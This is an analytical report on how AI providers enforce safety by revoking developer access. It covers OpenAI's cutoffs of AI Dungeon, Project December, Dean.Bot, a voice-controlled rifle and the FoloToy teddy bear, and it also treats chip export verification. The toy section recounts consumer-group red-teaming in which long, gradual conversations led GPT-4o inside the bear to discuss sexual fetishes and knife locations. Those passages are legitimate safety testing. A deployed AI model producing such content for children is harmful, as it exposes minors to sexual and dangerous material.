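An AI provider can revoke a deployer's API key so that the deployer's next request fails. The provider can therefore accept a customer it has some doubts about, watch the traffic and cut the customer off later if necessary. A chipmaker has to do most of its checking before the chips ship. Revocation can't undo harm a conversation has already caused, however, and a provider that publishes its model's weights is in much the same position as TSMC.

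Renting out chips falls between the two cases, because the data center keeps the hardware and can end a customer's access. Under the November 2026 rule, data centers that already provide large amounts of computing power to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents must obtain a license within 90 days to continue, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The US government can therefore try to end remote use of chips that left the factory years ago, even though it can't easily recover chips smuggled into China.

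### Finding a chip after the sale

Nvidia sells some AI chips directly, but others pass through server builders, distributors and small resellers. Under US law, Nvidia isn't responsible for what a reseller does unless it knows the reseller intends to divert the chips. But warning signs create a duty to ask questions, so Nvidia can't protect itself by avoiding information.

Inspectors can visit a data center and compare serial numbers with export records, but smugglers can fool them. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used a facility filled with non-working replica servers with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing whether the equipment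 runs and asking buyers at short notice to send back randomly chosen chips, which a buyer can't do if the chips are in another country.

A cheaper method is to time a chip's replies. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip answers with a signature that identifies it. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the answer comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than about 1,000 kilometers away. A slow answer proves less, because a busy network can delay the reply from a chip that hasn't moved. Measurements from several servers narrow down the location, though chips close to a border remain difficult to place. The method also reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. Avellar and Grunewald rate it as highly effective and suggest using it for continuous monitoring, with inspectors sent when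 a result looks odd.

The US Chip Security Act would make some form of verification compulsory. It was introduced in Congress in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Secretary would have to require that exported advanced chips have a mechanism for detecting illegal diversion. This could be inspections, statements from companies or location signals from the chip. Rehman (2026) reports in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that negotiators are considering including the bill in the annual defense act, whose final text was expected in December 2026. Rehman objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections without requiring surprise visits, so a smuggler could prepare for them.

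The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia and AMD belong, opposes the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives told him in private technical discussions that they could of course do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to a request to confirm his account.

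Three companies that develop location technology, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, support the bill. They told Congress that reliable verification would speed up export approvals and increase chip sales, according to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state outlet citing NBC. They acknowledged in their letter that they would benefit from the requirement. The chip industry fears that the requirement would reduce its exports.

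### Objections to remote shutdown

Knowing that a chip has moved doesn't stop anyone from using it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) raises the possibility that a chip could restrict its own operation when it detects that it is in a country under export controls. A remote shutdown command would go further, giving chipmakers roughly the power over a chip that AI providers have over an API key.

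Nvidia publicly rejects this idea. Its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., argued in August 2025 that kill switches and backdoors would give hackers and hostile governments a weakness to exploit and would damage trust in American technology. Chinese regulators had just summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained such functions, so the company also had sales to protect. Military buyers have a similar fear about AI models that a supplier could switch off.

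The security objection is serious. Anyone who stole the shutdown command could disable data centers that hospitals and banks depend on, and an error in locating chips could shut down an honest buyer's data center. An AI provider's power to revoke keys carries some of the same risks, but a deployer can often switch to another model within days, while a data center can't quickly replace thousands of chips. The objection is weaker against location checks alone, since a false alarm would lead to an inspection while the chips kept running.

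## OpenAI's early refusals: AI Dungeon, Project December and Dean.Bot

OpenAI could cut off customers from the day it began selling GPT-3, a model that continues whatever text it receives, because it kept the model's weights private and let customers use it only through its API. In September 2020, OpenAI explained that it needed the revenue and that the API made it easier to respond to misuse than publishing the model would have. Over the next few years, it cut off, or threatened to cut off, the makers of a fantasy game, a chatbot service, a campaign bot and a voice-controlled gun.

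### Approval before launch

Until late 2022, OpenAI required developers to get approval for any app that showed the model's output to more than five people, even in a private test. According to Packt's *Going live*, part of a programming guide to GPT-3, a developer who went ahead without approval could lose their API key immediately and without warning, and might never get another.

Applicants had to supply a LinkedIn profile, a video demonstration of the app and their plans for growth, according to Packt's *Completing the pre-launch review request*. Reviewers considered whether OpenAI supported that kind of use, who would use the app, how risky it was and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. They cared less about originality. A developer who asked about this on OpenAI's forum was told that the review existed mainly to make sure products were safe (*Successful Pre-launch Review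 Request examples*).

How open-ended an app was mattered a lot to OpenAI, because anyone could misuse an app that turned any prompt into large amounts of text. OpenAI said developers could constrain such an app by having a person check the output, limiting who used it, filtering or shortening the answers, keeping the model to set topics, or monitoring what users did. It also said it would cut off applications with "insufficient guardrails to limit misuse by end users", so a developer could lose access just for missing a safeguard, before anyone had been hurt.

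This was manageable while there were few apps. OpenAI's *GPT-3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) counted more than 300 that March. In November 2021 OpenAI dropped its waiting list for developers but kept the review and offered developers a free content filter, SiliconANGLE (2021) reported. A year later, shortly after ending the review, OpenAI also stopped requiring developers to register their applications. In its notice, which a developer quoted in the forum thread *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, it said that monitoring would be "more effective at preventing misuse while reducing up-front friction for developers". The change certainly reduced friction, but it is harder to tell whether monitoring prevented more misuse. By then, though, OpenAI had seen from AI Dungeon how little it could learn about an app before people used it.

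### AI Dungeon's filter

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game in which the player types what a character does and a model writes what happens next. Latitude, a startup in Utah, launched it in December 2019 on an OpenAI model that anyone could download, and the game gained 100,000 players in its first month. In July 2020, Latitude added GPT-3, a newer OpenAI model.

A game that accepted any prompt was risky by OpenAI's own criteria. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reports that OpenAI nonetheless promoted AI Dungeon in its marketing and exempted Latitude from the filters for profanity, hate speech and sexual content that it required most customers to use. Players had posted since the game's early months that it sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. Latitude had added an optional "safe mode" and banned some of the players who produced such content.

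OpenAI says a new monitoring system revealed in April 2021 that some players were typing words that led the game to generate stories about sex with children. OpenAI told Latitude to act immediately. Latitude says in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* that it noticed players publishing such stories early that year and had itself started the conversation with OpenAI. Both accounts could be true, since Latitude could find published stories, while OpenAI's system could also detect private ones.

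Latitude says OpenAI let it either build its own filters in a very short time or adopt OpenAI's, which also blocked topics common in adventure games, such as sex and fantasy violence. OpenAI was its only supplier of language models, and Latitude wrote that "the risk of getting shut down was real". Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content* reports that Latitude decided to build its own filter and began testing it on April 26 without telling players.

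The filter immediately blocked harmless sentences such as "I turn on my 8-year-old laptop", according to TechSpot's *Machine learning text adventure AI Dungeon now censored* (2021). An automated system banned some players by mistake. Latitude's staff also had to read private stories that the filter had flagged, which upset the many players who used the game to write erotica about adults. One player exploited a security flaw to download several hundred thousand adventures, analyzed 188,000 and found sexually explicit words in 31%. Players announced that they were canceling their subscriptions.

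Some of the banned players hadn't written the offending passages. Latitude had fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, on text it chose, and players found unsafe material in that text. Latitude removed the material and trained a new model, but the problem continued, and it concluded that OpenAI's original model had also learned from unsafe material. If that is right, OpenAI was more than linked to this harm in the United Nations' sense, because it had supplied a model prone to writing such scenes and had waived the filter that might have caught them.

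In August 2021 OpenAI and Latitude agreed on a compromise, which Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* describes. When a player's request triggered OpenAI's filter, Latitude's own models would answer it, though more slowly. Latitude stopped reading private stories the same month. It still prohibited sexual content involving children, but it was now responsible for enforcing that ban on the requests OpenAI's filter had flagged. Latitude later changed its main provider and redesigned the game so that it no longer depended on any single provider.

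OpenAI's threat worked quickly because Latitude had no other supplier to switch to. But the short deadline also led to a bad filter, and the experience gave Latitude a reason to find other suppliers. OpenAI could have avoided much of this by requiring a filter in July 2020, when Latitude was eager to get GPT-3.

The case also changed OpenAI's rules for everyone else. Steven Adler, who led its product safety team in 2021, wrote in an essay that DT Next reprinted as *Moral hazard* that the company banned erotic uses of its models after months of debate. He said users' attachment to chatbots was a bigger problem than the erotica, and could be dangerous for people with mental health problems. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it would allow erotica for verified adults, but it later put its plans for a sexually explicit chatbot on hold indefinitely, according to Inquirer's *OpenAI shelves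 plans for erotic chatbot*.

Customers who want an unfiltered model now have many options. Fortune interviewed 18 AI developers and founders and described an "uncensored" AI economy that OpenAI first spurred and that grew faster after Meta released its Llama models openly. Some sites in this economy offer sexual role-play with child characters.

### Project December

Jason Rohrer, an independent video game designer, opened Project December in 2020. For $5, a user could talk to ready-made chatbots, such as the friendly Samantha or C41N, which was supposed to regard humans as cockroaches. Users could also create a character by writing a short description and a sample line of speech. Because GPT-3 was expensive, each bot had a limited life. An account came with 1,000 credits, and 100 credits bought about 16 replies from GPT-3 before the bot "died".

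In the fall of 2020 Joshua Barbeau, whose fiancée Jessica Pereira had died eight years earlier, used the service to simulate her and talked with the simulation through the night. *The Simulation of Jessica* (Fagone, 2021) told his story in the San Francisco Chronicle on July 23, 2021. New users arrived, and Rohrer asked OpenAI for more capacity. Within days OpenAI raised concerns about what people could do with the site. The site had been running for about a year, and Rohrer admitted in a podcast interview that it had survived by "flying under OpenAI's radar", according to a transcript published by CodeNewbie.

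OpenAI told Rohrer to either restrict the service to prevent misuse or close it. Its terms included an automated monitoring tool, according to Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021). Rohrer understood this to mean recording every conversation and flagging some of them, and he refused. On September 1 he received an email ending his access, which he called "Samantha's death sentence".

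This is an unusually clear case of a cut-off over safety configuration alone. OpenAI had no consumer chatbot to protect in 2021, Rohrer was far too small to threaten its business, and neither side mentioned a dispute about money. OpenAI did have its reputation to consider, and it acted only after a newspaper wrote about the site. But it named the safeguard it wanted before it cut Rohrer off, which Mobileye did not do publicly when it left Tesla.

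### Rohrer's case against monitoring

OpenAI didn't answer press questions about the decision, so its reasons are known largely through Rohrer, who found them unconvincing. He said OpenAI feared that users would ask a bot for advice and follow it. For example, a depressed person might ask whether to kill himself and the bot might say yes, or a voter might ask whom to vote for. OpenAI was also concerned that people would train bots to be racist or overtly sexual.

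These worries were harder to dismiss because Project December let users invent a new character at any time. OpenAI could have tested Samantha before launch, but a new character's encouragement of self-harm could be detected only from its conversations. OpenAI's 2020 guidance had singled out this kind of open-ended app and suggested monitoring as one of the safeguards.

Rohrer's main objection was that the monitoring was a "gross violation" of privacy. He said that talking to a bot was "the most private conversation you can have", because no other person was involved. He also argued that his users were consenting adults who could decide what to type, and that OpenAI was acting as the morality police. He found the idea that such chatbots could be dangerous "laughable". He thought OpenAI's strict rules were blocking the most innovative uses of its technology, and he wanted more people to experience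 this kind of conversation. He considered simulating the dead more honest than what stage mediums do, because his users knew they were talking to a machine. His wife agreed on that point, but she thought that selling such simulations would exploit people's grief.

The privacy argument is weaker than it sounds, because GPT-3 ran only on OpenAI's systems and every message to a GPT-3 bot already went there. Project December also stored some of the text of its users' chats. Rohrer normally didn't look at it, but with Barbeau's permission he retrieved part of a conversation so that Fagone could check the story. Users were therefore relying on Rohrer's restraint, with no technical guarantee of privacy. Still, recording and flagging conversations would have been a further intrusion, especially if a stranger then read what someone had written to a dead fiancée. AI Dungeon's players had objected to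 the same thing a few months earlier. A program that looked for signs of suicidal thinking and displayed a helpline number, without saving the conversation, might have addressed both safety and privacy, but neither side's public account mentions such a compromise.

Rohrer was wrong to laugh at the danger. Adler notes in his essay that by 2025 a family was suing OpenAI over the suicide of their teenage son, who had discussed his plans with ChatGPT. The case supports OpenAI's reasons for wanting safeguards in 2021, but it also shows that OpenAI later failed to prevent the same kind of harm in its own product.

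His point about consent is stronger for most users, who were adults paying for an unusual toy, than for someone in despair. Barbeau seems to have benefited from the chats, which Fagone thought had eased his guilt at surviving Pereira. But Pereira's sister Amanda doubted that this was a healthy way to cope, and she asked what would happen if the AI became unavailable and the user had to grieve a second time. That risk is equally a reason to be cautious about offering such a service and about switching one off. A provider that cuts off a companion chatbot should count that second grief among the losses and give users time to say goodbye.

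### What Rohrer used instead

Rohrer had prepared for the cut-off by connecting Project December to GPT-J, an open-source competitor to GPT-3 from the research group EleutherAI. Mitchell (2022) reports in *Repetition and Defamiliarization in AI Dungeon and Project December* that Rohrer announced a new "G4 engine" on September 3, two days after OpenAI's email. Futurism reported that Samantha ran on weaker models for a time before Rohrer decided to shut the chatbot down. Mitchell describes the site itself as still open to new customers in January 2022.

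In the terms of the earlier calculation, substitution was certain. It isn't clear whether the substitute did more or less harm. Less convincing bots may have had less influence over vulnerable users and inspired less attachment, but OpenAI could no longer see the conversations, and Rohrer still had no monitoring. OpenAI had followed a fair procedure. It stated its conditions and ended access only after he refused them. This ended its part in a service it considered unsafe, but didn't make the service safer in the way it had asked.

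### Dean.Bot and the gun mount

Dean.Bot imitated the voice of Dean Phillips, a congressman running against Joe Biden for the Democratic presidential nomination, and talked with voters live. A super PAC (a group that can raise unlimited money to support a candidate but must operate independently of the campaign) paid the startup Delphi to build it with OpenAI's technology. The Washington Post reported on the bot on January 19, 2024, four days before the New Hampshire primary. OpenAI suspended Delphi's account late that day, according to a Reuters report carried by 21st Century Chronicle.

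The Hill's *OpenAI bans developer of Dean Phillips bot, its first known political restriction* reports that OpenAI said Delphi had been "knowingly violating" its rules against political campaigning and against impersonating a person without consent. Delphi replied that it had misunderstood the terms. NY1's *OpenAI suspends company over Dean Phillips voice bot* (2024) reports that Delphi had included a disclaimer that the bot was an AI tool.

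There is some reason to believe Delphi about the impersonation rule. A 2023 version of OpenAI's usage policies allowed products that simulated a person without consent if they were clearly labeled as simulations, and OpenAI revised the policies on January 10, 2024, nine days before the suspension. Breaking the ban on campaigning is harder to excuse, because a bot that a super PAC commissions just before a primary is obviously campaign material. Suspending the account was sensible with voting four days away, since OpenAI could restore it if Delphi dropped the bot. The super PAC planned to try again with an open-source model, according to The Verge's *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*.

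A year later OpenAI cut off an engineer known online as STS 3D for breaking its rule against using its models for weapons. He had mounted a rifle on a motorized device and connected it to OpenAI's Realtime API, a service for live spoken conversation. In a video that spread on Reddit, he told the system that they were under attack from the front left and front right, and the rifle turned and fired what appeared to be blanks at the walls. The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks developer who linked ChatGPT to weapons system* points out that OpenAI itself had military contracts.

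OpenAI said it had "proactively identified" the violation, Tangermann reports in *OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle*. According to the rest of the statement, quoted in Slashdot's 2025 piece of the same title, OpenAI acted before a journalist contacted it. This doesn't establish whether it found the gun in its logs or saw the public video. OpenAI also didn't say how long the engineer had been using the API, so it is impossible to judge how quickly it acted.

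### From approval to enforcement

The old review would probably have stopped Dean.Bot. Delphi would have had to describe the bot's purpose and intended users and send a video, and a reviewer could have refused it in a few minutes, before any voter spoke to it. The gun might have escaped review, because a developer working alone didn't reach the five-person threshold. The review did little about AI Dungeon, which OpenAI knew well and had exempted from its filters, or about Project December, which ran for a year before OpenAI raised any concerns. Reviewers assessing a developer's plans couldn't predict what thousands of users would type.

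Without the review, developers benefit from delay, because an app can stay online until somebody notices a problem. By then it has users who will lose something if it closes.

Enforcement after launch also depends on what the provider notices. OpenAI acted on Project December and Dean.Bot after newspapers had written about them, and the gun had appeared in a viral video. AI Dungeon is the only case in which OpenAI said its own monitoring had found the problem in the traffic. These cases probably overstate the role of publicity because they are the ones that became public, but an app with the same faults that attracted less attention would probably last longer.

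OpenAI requires advance approval for national security and law enforcement uses, and now also for models trained to find and exploit security flaws, according to its *Changelog*. A toy company can still launch a teddy bear that runs on an ordinary model without prior approval.

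## OpenAI and the FoloToy teddy bear

FoloToy, a toymaker based in Singapore, sold a $99 teddy bear called Kumma that had a speaker inside and ran by default on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In November 2025 a US consumer group published conversations in which Kumma explained where to find knives and talked at length about sexual fetishes. OpenAI cut FoloToy off within about a week. Kumma was on sale again before the end of the month, apparently with another company's model.

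### PIRG's toy tests

The consumer group was the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, which publishes a yearly report on dangerous toys. For the 40th edition, *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, released on November 13, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four toys with chatbots inside for $97 to $199 each. One, a plastic robot named Robot MINI, couldn't hold an internet connection long enough for a full test. The other three were Kumma; Miko 3, a small wheeled robot; and Grok, a stuffed rocket made by Curio and unrelated to xAI's chatbot of the same name.

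The researchers asked each toy where to find guns, knives, matches, pills and plastic bags. They also raised sex, drugs and violence, first in short exchanges and then in conversations of ten minutes to an hour. They set the user's age to five on Grok and Miko 3 for many of the tests, but Kumma had no age setting.

| Toy | Advertised ages | Dangerous objects it helped locate | Mature topics in long conversations |
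|---|---|---|---|
| Kumma | None given | Knives, pills, matches, plastic bags | Discussed many sexual topics explicitly |
| Miko 3 | 5 to 10 | Matches, plastic bags | Forgot earlier messages, so long conversations were hardly possible |
| Grok | 3 to 12 | Plastic bags | Kept to its limits, for example refusing to discuss weapons |

These results are examples and don't measure how often the toys fail. The toys answered the same question differently on different occasions, and the testers were adults looking for faults.

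### Kumma's answers

When asked about knives, Kumma suggested looking in a kitchen drawer or a knife block on the countertop, and said the child should ask an adult for help. When asked what cocaine was, it gave a short warning and changed the subject. Many parents would accept the answer about cocaine, and even the answer about knives contains little that a child couldn't learn by looking around the kitchen.

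The bear's most widely reported answer gave numbered steps for lighting a match, which it compared to "a tiny guitar strum". Kumma's owners could choose another model through a website, and the researchers got those steps after switching the bear to Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) mentions the match advice in its account of why OpenAI acted, but not that another company's model produced it. OpenAI would not have received that conversation, so even perfect monitoring of its own traffic would have missed it.

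The sexual conversations did run on GPT-4o. In one, a researcher started with the cartoon Peppa Pig and ideas for a date, then mentioned "kink". Kumma explained the idea, listed several kinds and asked which would be most fun to explore. In other conversations it described sexual positions and brought up teacher-student and parent-child role-play without being prompted about either.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a child would be unlikely to ask such questions, and the researcher had been persistent in the most explicit conversation. Still, Kumma kept adding sexual ideas that the researcher hadn't raised. It also gave tips on being a good kisser when asked about a school crush, a question a ten-year-old might well ask.

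OpenAI had already said in August 2025 that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations, because parts of a model's safety training "may degrade" as the exchange grows. One likely reason is that, after half an hour, the model is continuing a conversation in which a teddy bear has already discussed sex several times, and the toymaker's original instructions are a small part of its input.

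Miko 3 avoided the problem crudely, by usually keeping nothing from one question to the next. When a researcher told it his favorite color and then asked what it was, he got no answer. This probably made the robot duller, but it also stopped anyone from leading it gradually toward a forbidden subject. A toymaker can choose how much of the conversation to send with each request, and a provider could ask it to send less.

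### Safeguards that the toymakers chose or only advertised

At least three of the four toys seemed to use some OpenAI technology. Curio's privacy policy, for instance, lists OpenAI and Perplexity among the companies that may receive a child's information. Yet Curio's rocket refused questions that FoloToy's bear answered. The toys may have used different models, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the toymaker's safety configuration makes a large difference. It also supports acting against one toymaker before banning all of them.

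But OpenAI couldn't have relied on toymakers' descriptions of their safeguards. FoloToy advertised a dashboard where parents could monitor their child's experience, but the researchers found that it showed nothing about how a child used the bear. Miko sold a subscription with daily time limits, but when the researchers set a 30-minute limit, the robot kept working past it because the limit applied only to part of the phone app. Miko's weekly report also showed 19 minutes of use when the researchers had used the robot for more than an hour.

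Kumma also started talking before FoloToy had asked for a parent's consent. US law requires companies to get that consent before they collect personal data from a child under 13, and OpenAI's 2025 services agreement required it too. OpenAI wouldn't have found this in its logs, but anyone who unboxed the bear and pressed its paw could have noticed it.

A provider that checks only for sex and violence would probably allow some of the other behavior that worried PIRG. Miko 3 told a researcher it would feel "very sad" if he left. When a researcher said he wanted to play with his friends, it started a nursery-rhyme video.

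### The suspension and the return to sale

OPB reported on November 20 that OpenAI had suspended FoloToy earlier that week. OpenAI said the suspension was for violating its policies, but it doesn't seem to have said publicly which rule FoloToy broke or what FoloToy would have to change to regain access.

FoloToy stopped selling the bear at about the same time. It first announced a halt to sales of "the affected product", according to OODA Loop's *AI-Powered Stuffed Animal Pulled From Market After Disturbing Interactions With Children*. It then told PIRG that it had suspended sales of all its products and was auditing them. The public accounts don't establish whether FoloToy or OpenAI acted first.

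The audit took a week, and the bear still cost $99 when it went back on sale. Gizmodo's *AI Teddy Bear That Talked Fetishes and Knives Is Back* reports that FoloToy announced the gradual return of its toys on a Monday, which would be November 24. MustShareNews' *S’pore firm’s AI teddy back on shelves after suspension* dates the announcement to Tuesday, November 25, perhaps because it was already Tuesday in Singapore.

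FoloToy's *Building AI Toys for Families* describes the pause as "a choice" that no regulator had required. The company says it tightened its rules on content and topics and applied them through its own cloud system, where users can't change them. The new rules should have reached bears already sold, since Kumma needs an internet connection to talk. But a week is a short time to test a toy whose worst behavior appeared in conversations of up to an hour, and the audit was internal.

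PIRG tested the bear again and published a second report on December 11 (the date comes from a PIRG email reposted in Giese, 2026, *AI chatbots aren't for kids...so why are they in toys*). FoloToy quotes PIRG as finding Kumma "better behaved". FoloToy has an obvious interest in repeating that phrase, but PIRG had exposed the bear a month earlier, so its judgment is better evidence than the company's own assurances. The phrase doesn't mean that PIRG considered the bear safe, and Combs (2025) reports that PIRG acknowledged FoloToy's changes while warning of wider problems with AI toys.

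### Conflicting accounts of the new model

In late November, FoloToy said on its website that Kumma now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. AFP reported this in eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*, and MustShareNews found the same. But Landymore's *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* reports that in March 2026 FoloToy was still claiming to offer access to GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model. OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access remained revoked.

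Kumma could have offered both Coze and GPT-5.1, since it had offered a choice of models before the scandal and FoloToy says its toys don't depend on a single provider by default. It is less clear how FoloToy could offer GPT-5.1 if OpenAI had cut it off. PIRG thought the claim might be false. Landymore suggests that FoloToy could have opened a new account under another name, or could be using one of OpenAI's open-weight models, in which case the label would still be wrong because GPT-5.1 isn't open-weight. FoloToy might also have bought access through a reseller, although there is no evidence that it did.

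OpenAI's March statement, the latest public information on the matter, doesn't establish which model was generating the bear's answers. OpenAI could investigate by buying a bear, selecting GPT-5.1, saying an unusual sentence to it and searching its own logs for that sentence. A match would identify the account, but finding none would be less conclusive because the request might have gone through a reseller.

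If FoloToy did regain access under another name, OpenAI had closed an account without cutting off the company. To enforce a ban, a provider needs to know who owns an account as well as which API key it uses.

### The rules for building children's products

Model providers generally set a minimum age for their own chatbots and separate conditions for developers. OpenAI says ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over but lets toymakers use its models in products for younger children. When PIRG asked about this before its November report, OpenAI pointed to its usage policy, its monitoring and its moderation tools. Murray and colleagues couldn't tell whether developers had to use those tools.

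OpenAI also told PIRG that nobody under 13 may use any of its models. That is hard to reconcile with letting companies put its models in toys for three-year-olds. OpenAI may have meant that children can't hold accounts, but a child talking to the bear is using the model in any ordinary sense.

A reasonable argument for separate rules is that a general chatbot has to answer adults' questions, whereas a toymaker can restrict a model to stories and spelling games, screen every answer and involve the parents. This argument holds only if the toymaker does these things and someone checks that it does.

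Anthropic sets a minimum age of 18 for its own chatbot. NBC News Clone's *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, a rewritten version of an NBC News story, reports that Anthropic showed its guidelines for products serving minors to developers who signed up as an organization, but not to those who signed up as an individual. The same article notes that xAI bans children under 13 in its consumer terms but has no such wording in its terms for businesses.

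Google's ban on using the Gemini API in products for under-18s is the strictest rule, but PIRG found five toys for sale that were advertised as running on Gemini. Google itself had published a customer case study about Miko. To Murray and colleagues, it seemed to imply that Gemini helped provide the guardrails for Miko's robots. The case study doesn't prove a breach, because Miko may have had a different contract with Google, but it suggests that Google wasn't trying to keep its technology out of every toy.

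PIRG also found more than 20 toys whose sellers claimed they used OpenAI's models. Some misspelled the models' names or said they used both OpenAI and Google, so the true number could be lower. It could also be higher, since a toymaker doesn't have to name its supplier.

### PIRG's developer accounts

In March 2026, PIRG published the results of signing up as a developer with five AI providers. Its staff used the name "PIRG AI Toy Inc.", according to da Costa in *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. Landymore reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions" and required only basic details such as an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what PIRG planned to build and whether it was for minors.

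PIRG then built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, taking less than 15 minutes on each. NBC News Clone identifies the three as Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Provider | Minimum age for its own chatbot | Asked whether the product was for minors | PIRG built a simulated bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 13 | No | Yes |
| Google | 13 | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | 18 | Yes | Yes |
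| Meta | 13 | No | No |
| xAI | 13 | No | No |

The experiment shows that a company with "Toy" in its name could start building a children's chatbot before anyone at these providers had looked at its plans. Google did worst, because it bans such products. Anthropic asked about minors and then gave PIRG access, which didn't contradict its policy. But the question was useful only if someone at Anthropic followed up on the answer, and a test lasting a few minutes couldn't show whether anyone would.

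The experiment also provides little evidence about monitoring after launch. No children talked to PIRG's bear, and no published account describes it producing anything harmful. A provider might let a developer experiment freely and then intervene when thousands of conversations with children begin. OpenAI relied on this kind of later enforcement in its answer to PIRG, saying that its rules applied to every developer using its API, that it acted when it found violations, and that it ran classifiers to help prevent harm to minors.

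R.J. Cross, a coauthor of both PIRG reports, told Futurism that an AI company should at least want a list of everyone who has said they plan to make a product for children. Keeping one would take little effort. Developers could lie, but the lie would give the provider a simple reason to end the contract, as false answers on a questionnaire do under the opioid distributors' settlement. The provider could also use the list to apply stricter classifiers to toys. Otherwise, a classifier may have trouble recognizing that a conversation about adult sexuality involves a stuffed bear, unless the toymaker's instructions to the model mention the bear.

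### Pressure from lawmakers and campaigners

US politicians have mostly directed their demands at toymakers. On December 17, 2025, two senators wrote to FoloToy, Curio, Miko, Mattel and two other companies to ask what safeguards they used (Office of Senator Blackburn, *Blackburn & Blumenthal Press Toy Makers on AI-Powered Toys*, 2025). In a letter dated March 12, 2026, senators urged the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to use its full authority against companies that deceive buyers or treat them unfairly (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). The FTC had already taken action in 2025 against Apitor, which it accused of collecting children's locations without parental consent.

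In September 2025, the FTC also ordered OpenAI and six other companies to report on how their chatbots may affect children and teenagers. The following month, senators announced the GUARD Act, a bill that would ban companion chatbots for minors.

A California bill, SB 867, proposed a four-year moratorium on selling and developing toys with AI chatbots in them. On January 29, 2026, the bill's author wrote to OpenAI and Mattel because they had announced a partnership the year before. He told them that any product of their collaboration must avoid the failures PIRG had found (California State Senate, 2026). A toymaker cut off by OpenAI could switch to another model, but switching wouldn't get it around a moratorium. The moratorium would also keep toys from more careful makers off the market.

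Other companies' AI toys have similar problems. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested Miko 3 and toys from Curio and Bondu in January. All had guardrails, but 27% of their outputs were inappropriate for children, including some about self-harm and drugs. That figure depends on what the testers chose to ask, so the rate in ordinary use may be different. Still, cutting off one toymaker did not solve the problem across the market.

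Fairplay's *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from AI toy companies* calls on toymakers to disclose how they test their products. It quotes Cross as saying that companies could easily have spotted many of the faults if they had looked. PIRG was still complaining in late May 2026 that AI companies did almost no vetting of developers, according to the email that Giese reposted.

### Whether the suspension changed the bear

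Kumma improved after the scandal, but OpenAI's suspension was only one of the pressures on FoloToy. The company also faced worldwide press coverage and had stopped its own sales just before the holidays. FoloToy would have needed to fix the bear even if OpenAI had done nothing, because parents had read what the bear said.

The suspension probably forced FoloToy to change the default model. In the earlier calculation, repair and substitution were alternatives, but FoloToy did both within about a week. Substitution was easy because the bear already worked with other companies' models. Owners could switch it from OpenAI to Mistral on a website.

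OpenAI called its action a suspension, but it announced no conditions for lifting it and still described the access as revoked four months later, so in practice it was closer to a termination. OpenAI had told the maker of Project December which safeguard it wanted, but any similar instructions to FoloToy haven't become public. OpenAI could have required parental consent, a second filter on every answer and an independent test of hour-long conversations, then restored access once the bear passed. FoloToy might have refused and gone to Coze anyway.

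Even so, OpenAI had good reason to act quickly. Children might have been talking to the bear that evening, the sexual conversations had come from OpenAI's model, and the loss from switching off a toy for a few weeks was small. The case for a commercial motive is weak. OpenAI's partner Mattel competes with FoloToy, but OpenAI continued to supply several other children's toymakers. Protecting its reputation is a more plausible second motive, since OpenAI was already facing the lawsuit over a teenager's suicide.

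### Whether OpenAI would have acted without PIRG

OpenAI suspended FoloToy only after PIRG had published the transcripts, and it probably wouldn't have acted when it did without them. PIRG's sexual conversations with Kumma passed through OpenAI's systems, and some of PIRG's tests lasted up to an hour, but there is no sign in PIRG's account that a classifier or an employee interrupted them. FoloToy wasn't hiding that OpenAI was its supplier.

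OpenAI may have closed other toymakers' accounts without publicity, in which case the Kumma case makes OpenAI's monitoring look worse than it is. It may also have had a concern about FoloToy that it hadn't yet investigated. But OpenAI has not said that it found this problem itself, whereas it did say so about the voice-controlled gun.

An outside tester knew that the conversation was coming from a teddy bear, information that OpenAI's classifiers did not have. OpenAI could get the same information by buying and testing toys that claim to use its models. Twenty such toys would cost roughly $2,000 to $4,000 at the prices PIRG paid for its four, and one employee could talk to each of them for an hour in less than three working days.

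## Microsoft and Israeli military surveillance

OpenAI could have looked for the teddy bear's sexual conversations because they passed through its systems. It was much harder for Microsoft to check how the Israeli military was using Azure, its platform for renting out storage, computing power and AI services, because it had promised customers that it wouldn't look at what they stored. In September 2025 Microsoft nevertheless disabled some of those services for a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense, after finding evidence that supported press reports of mass surveillance.

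### The first review and the second

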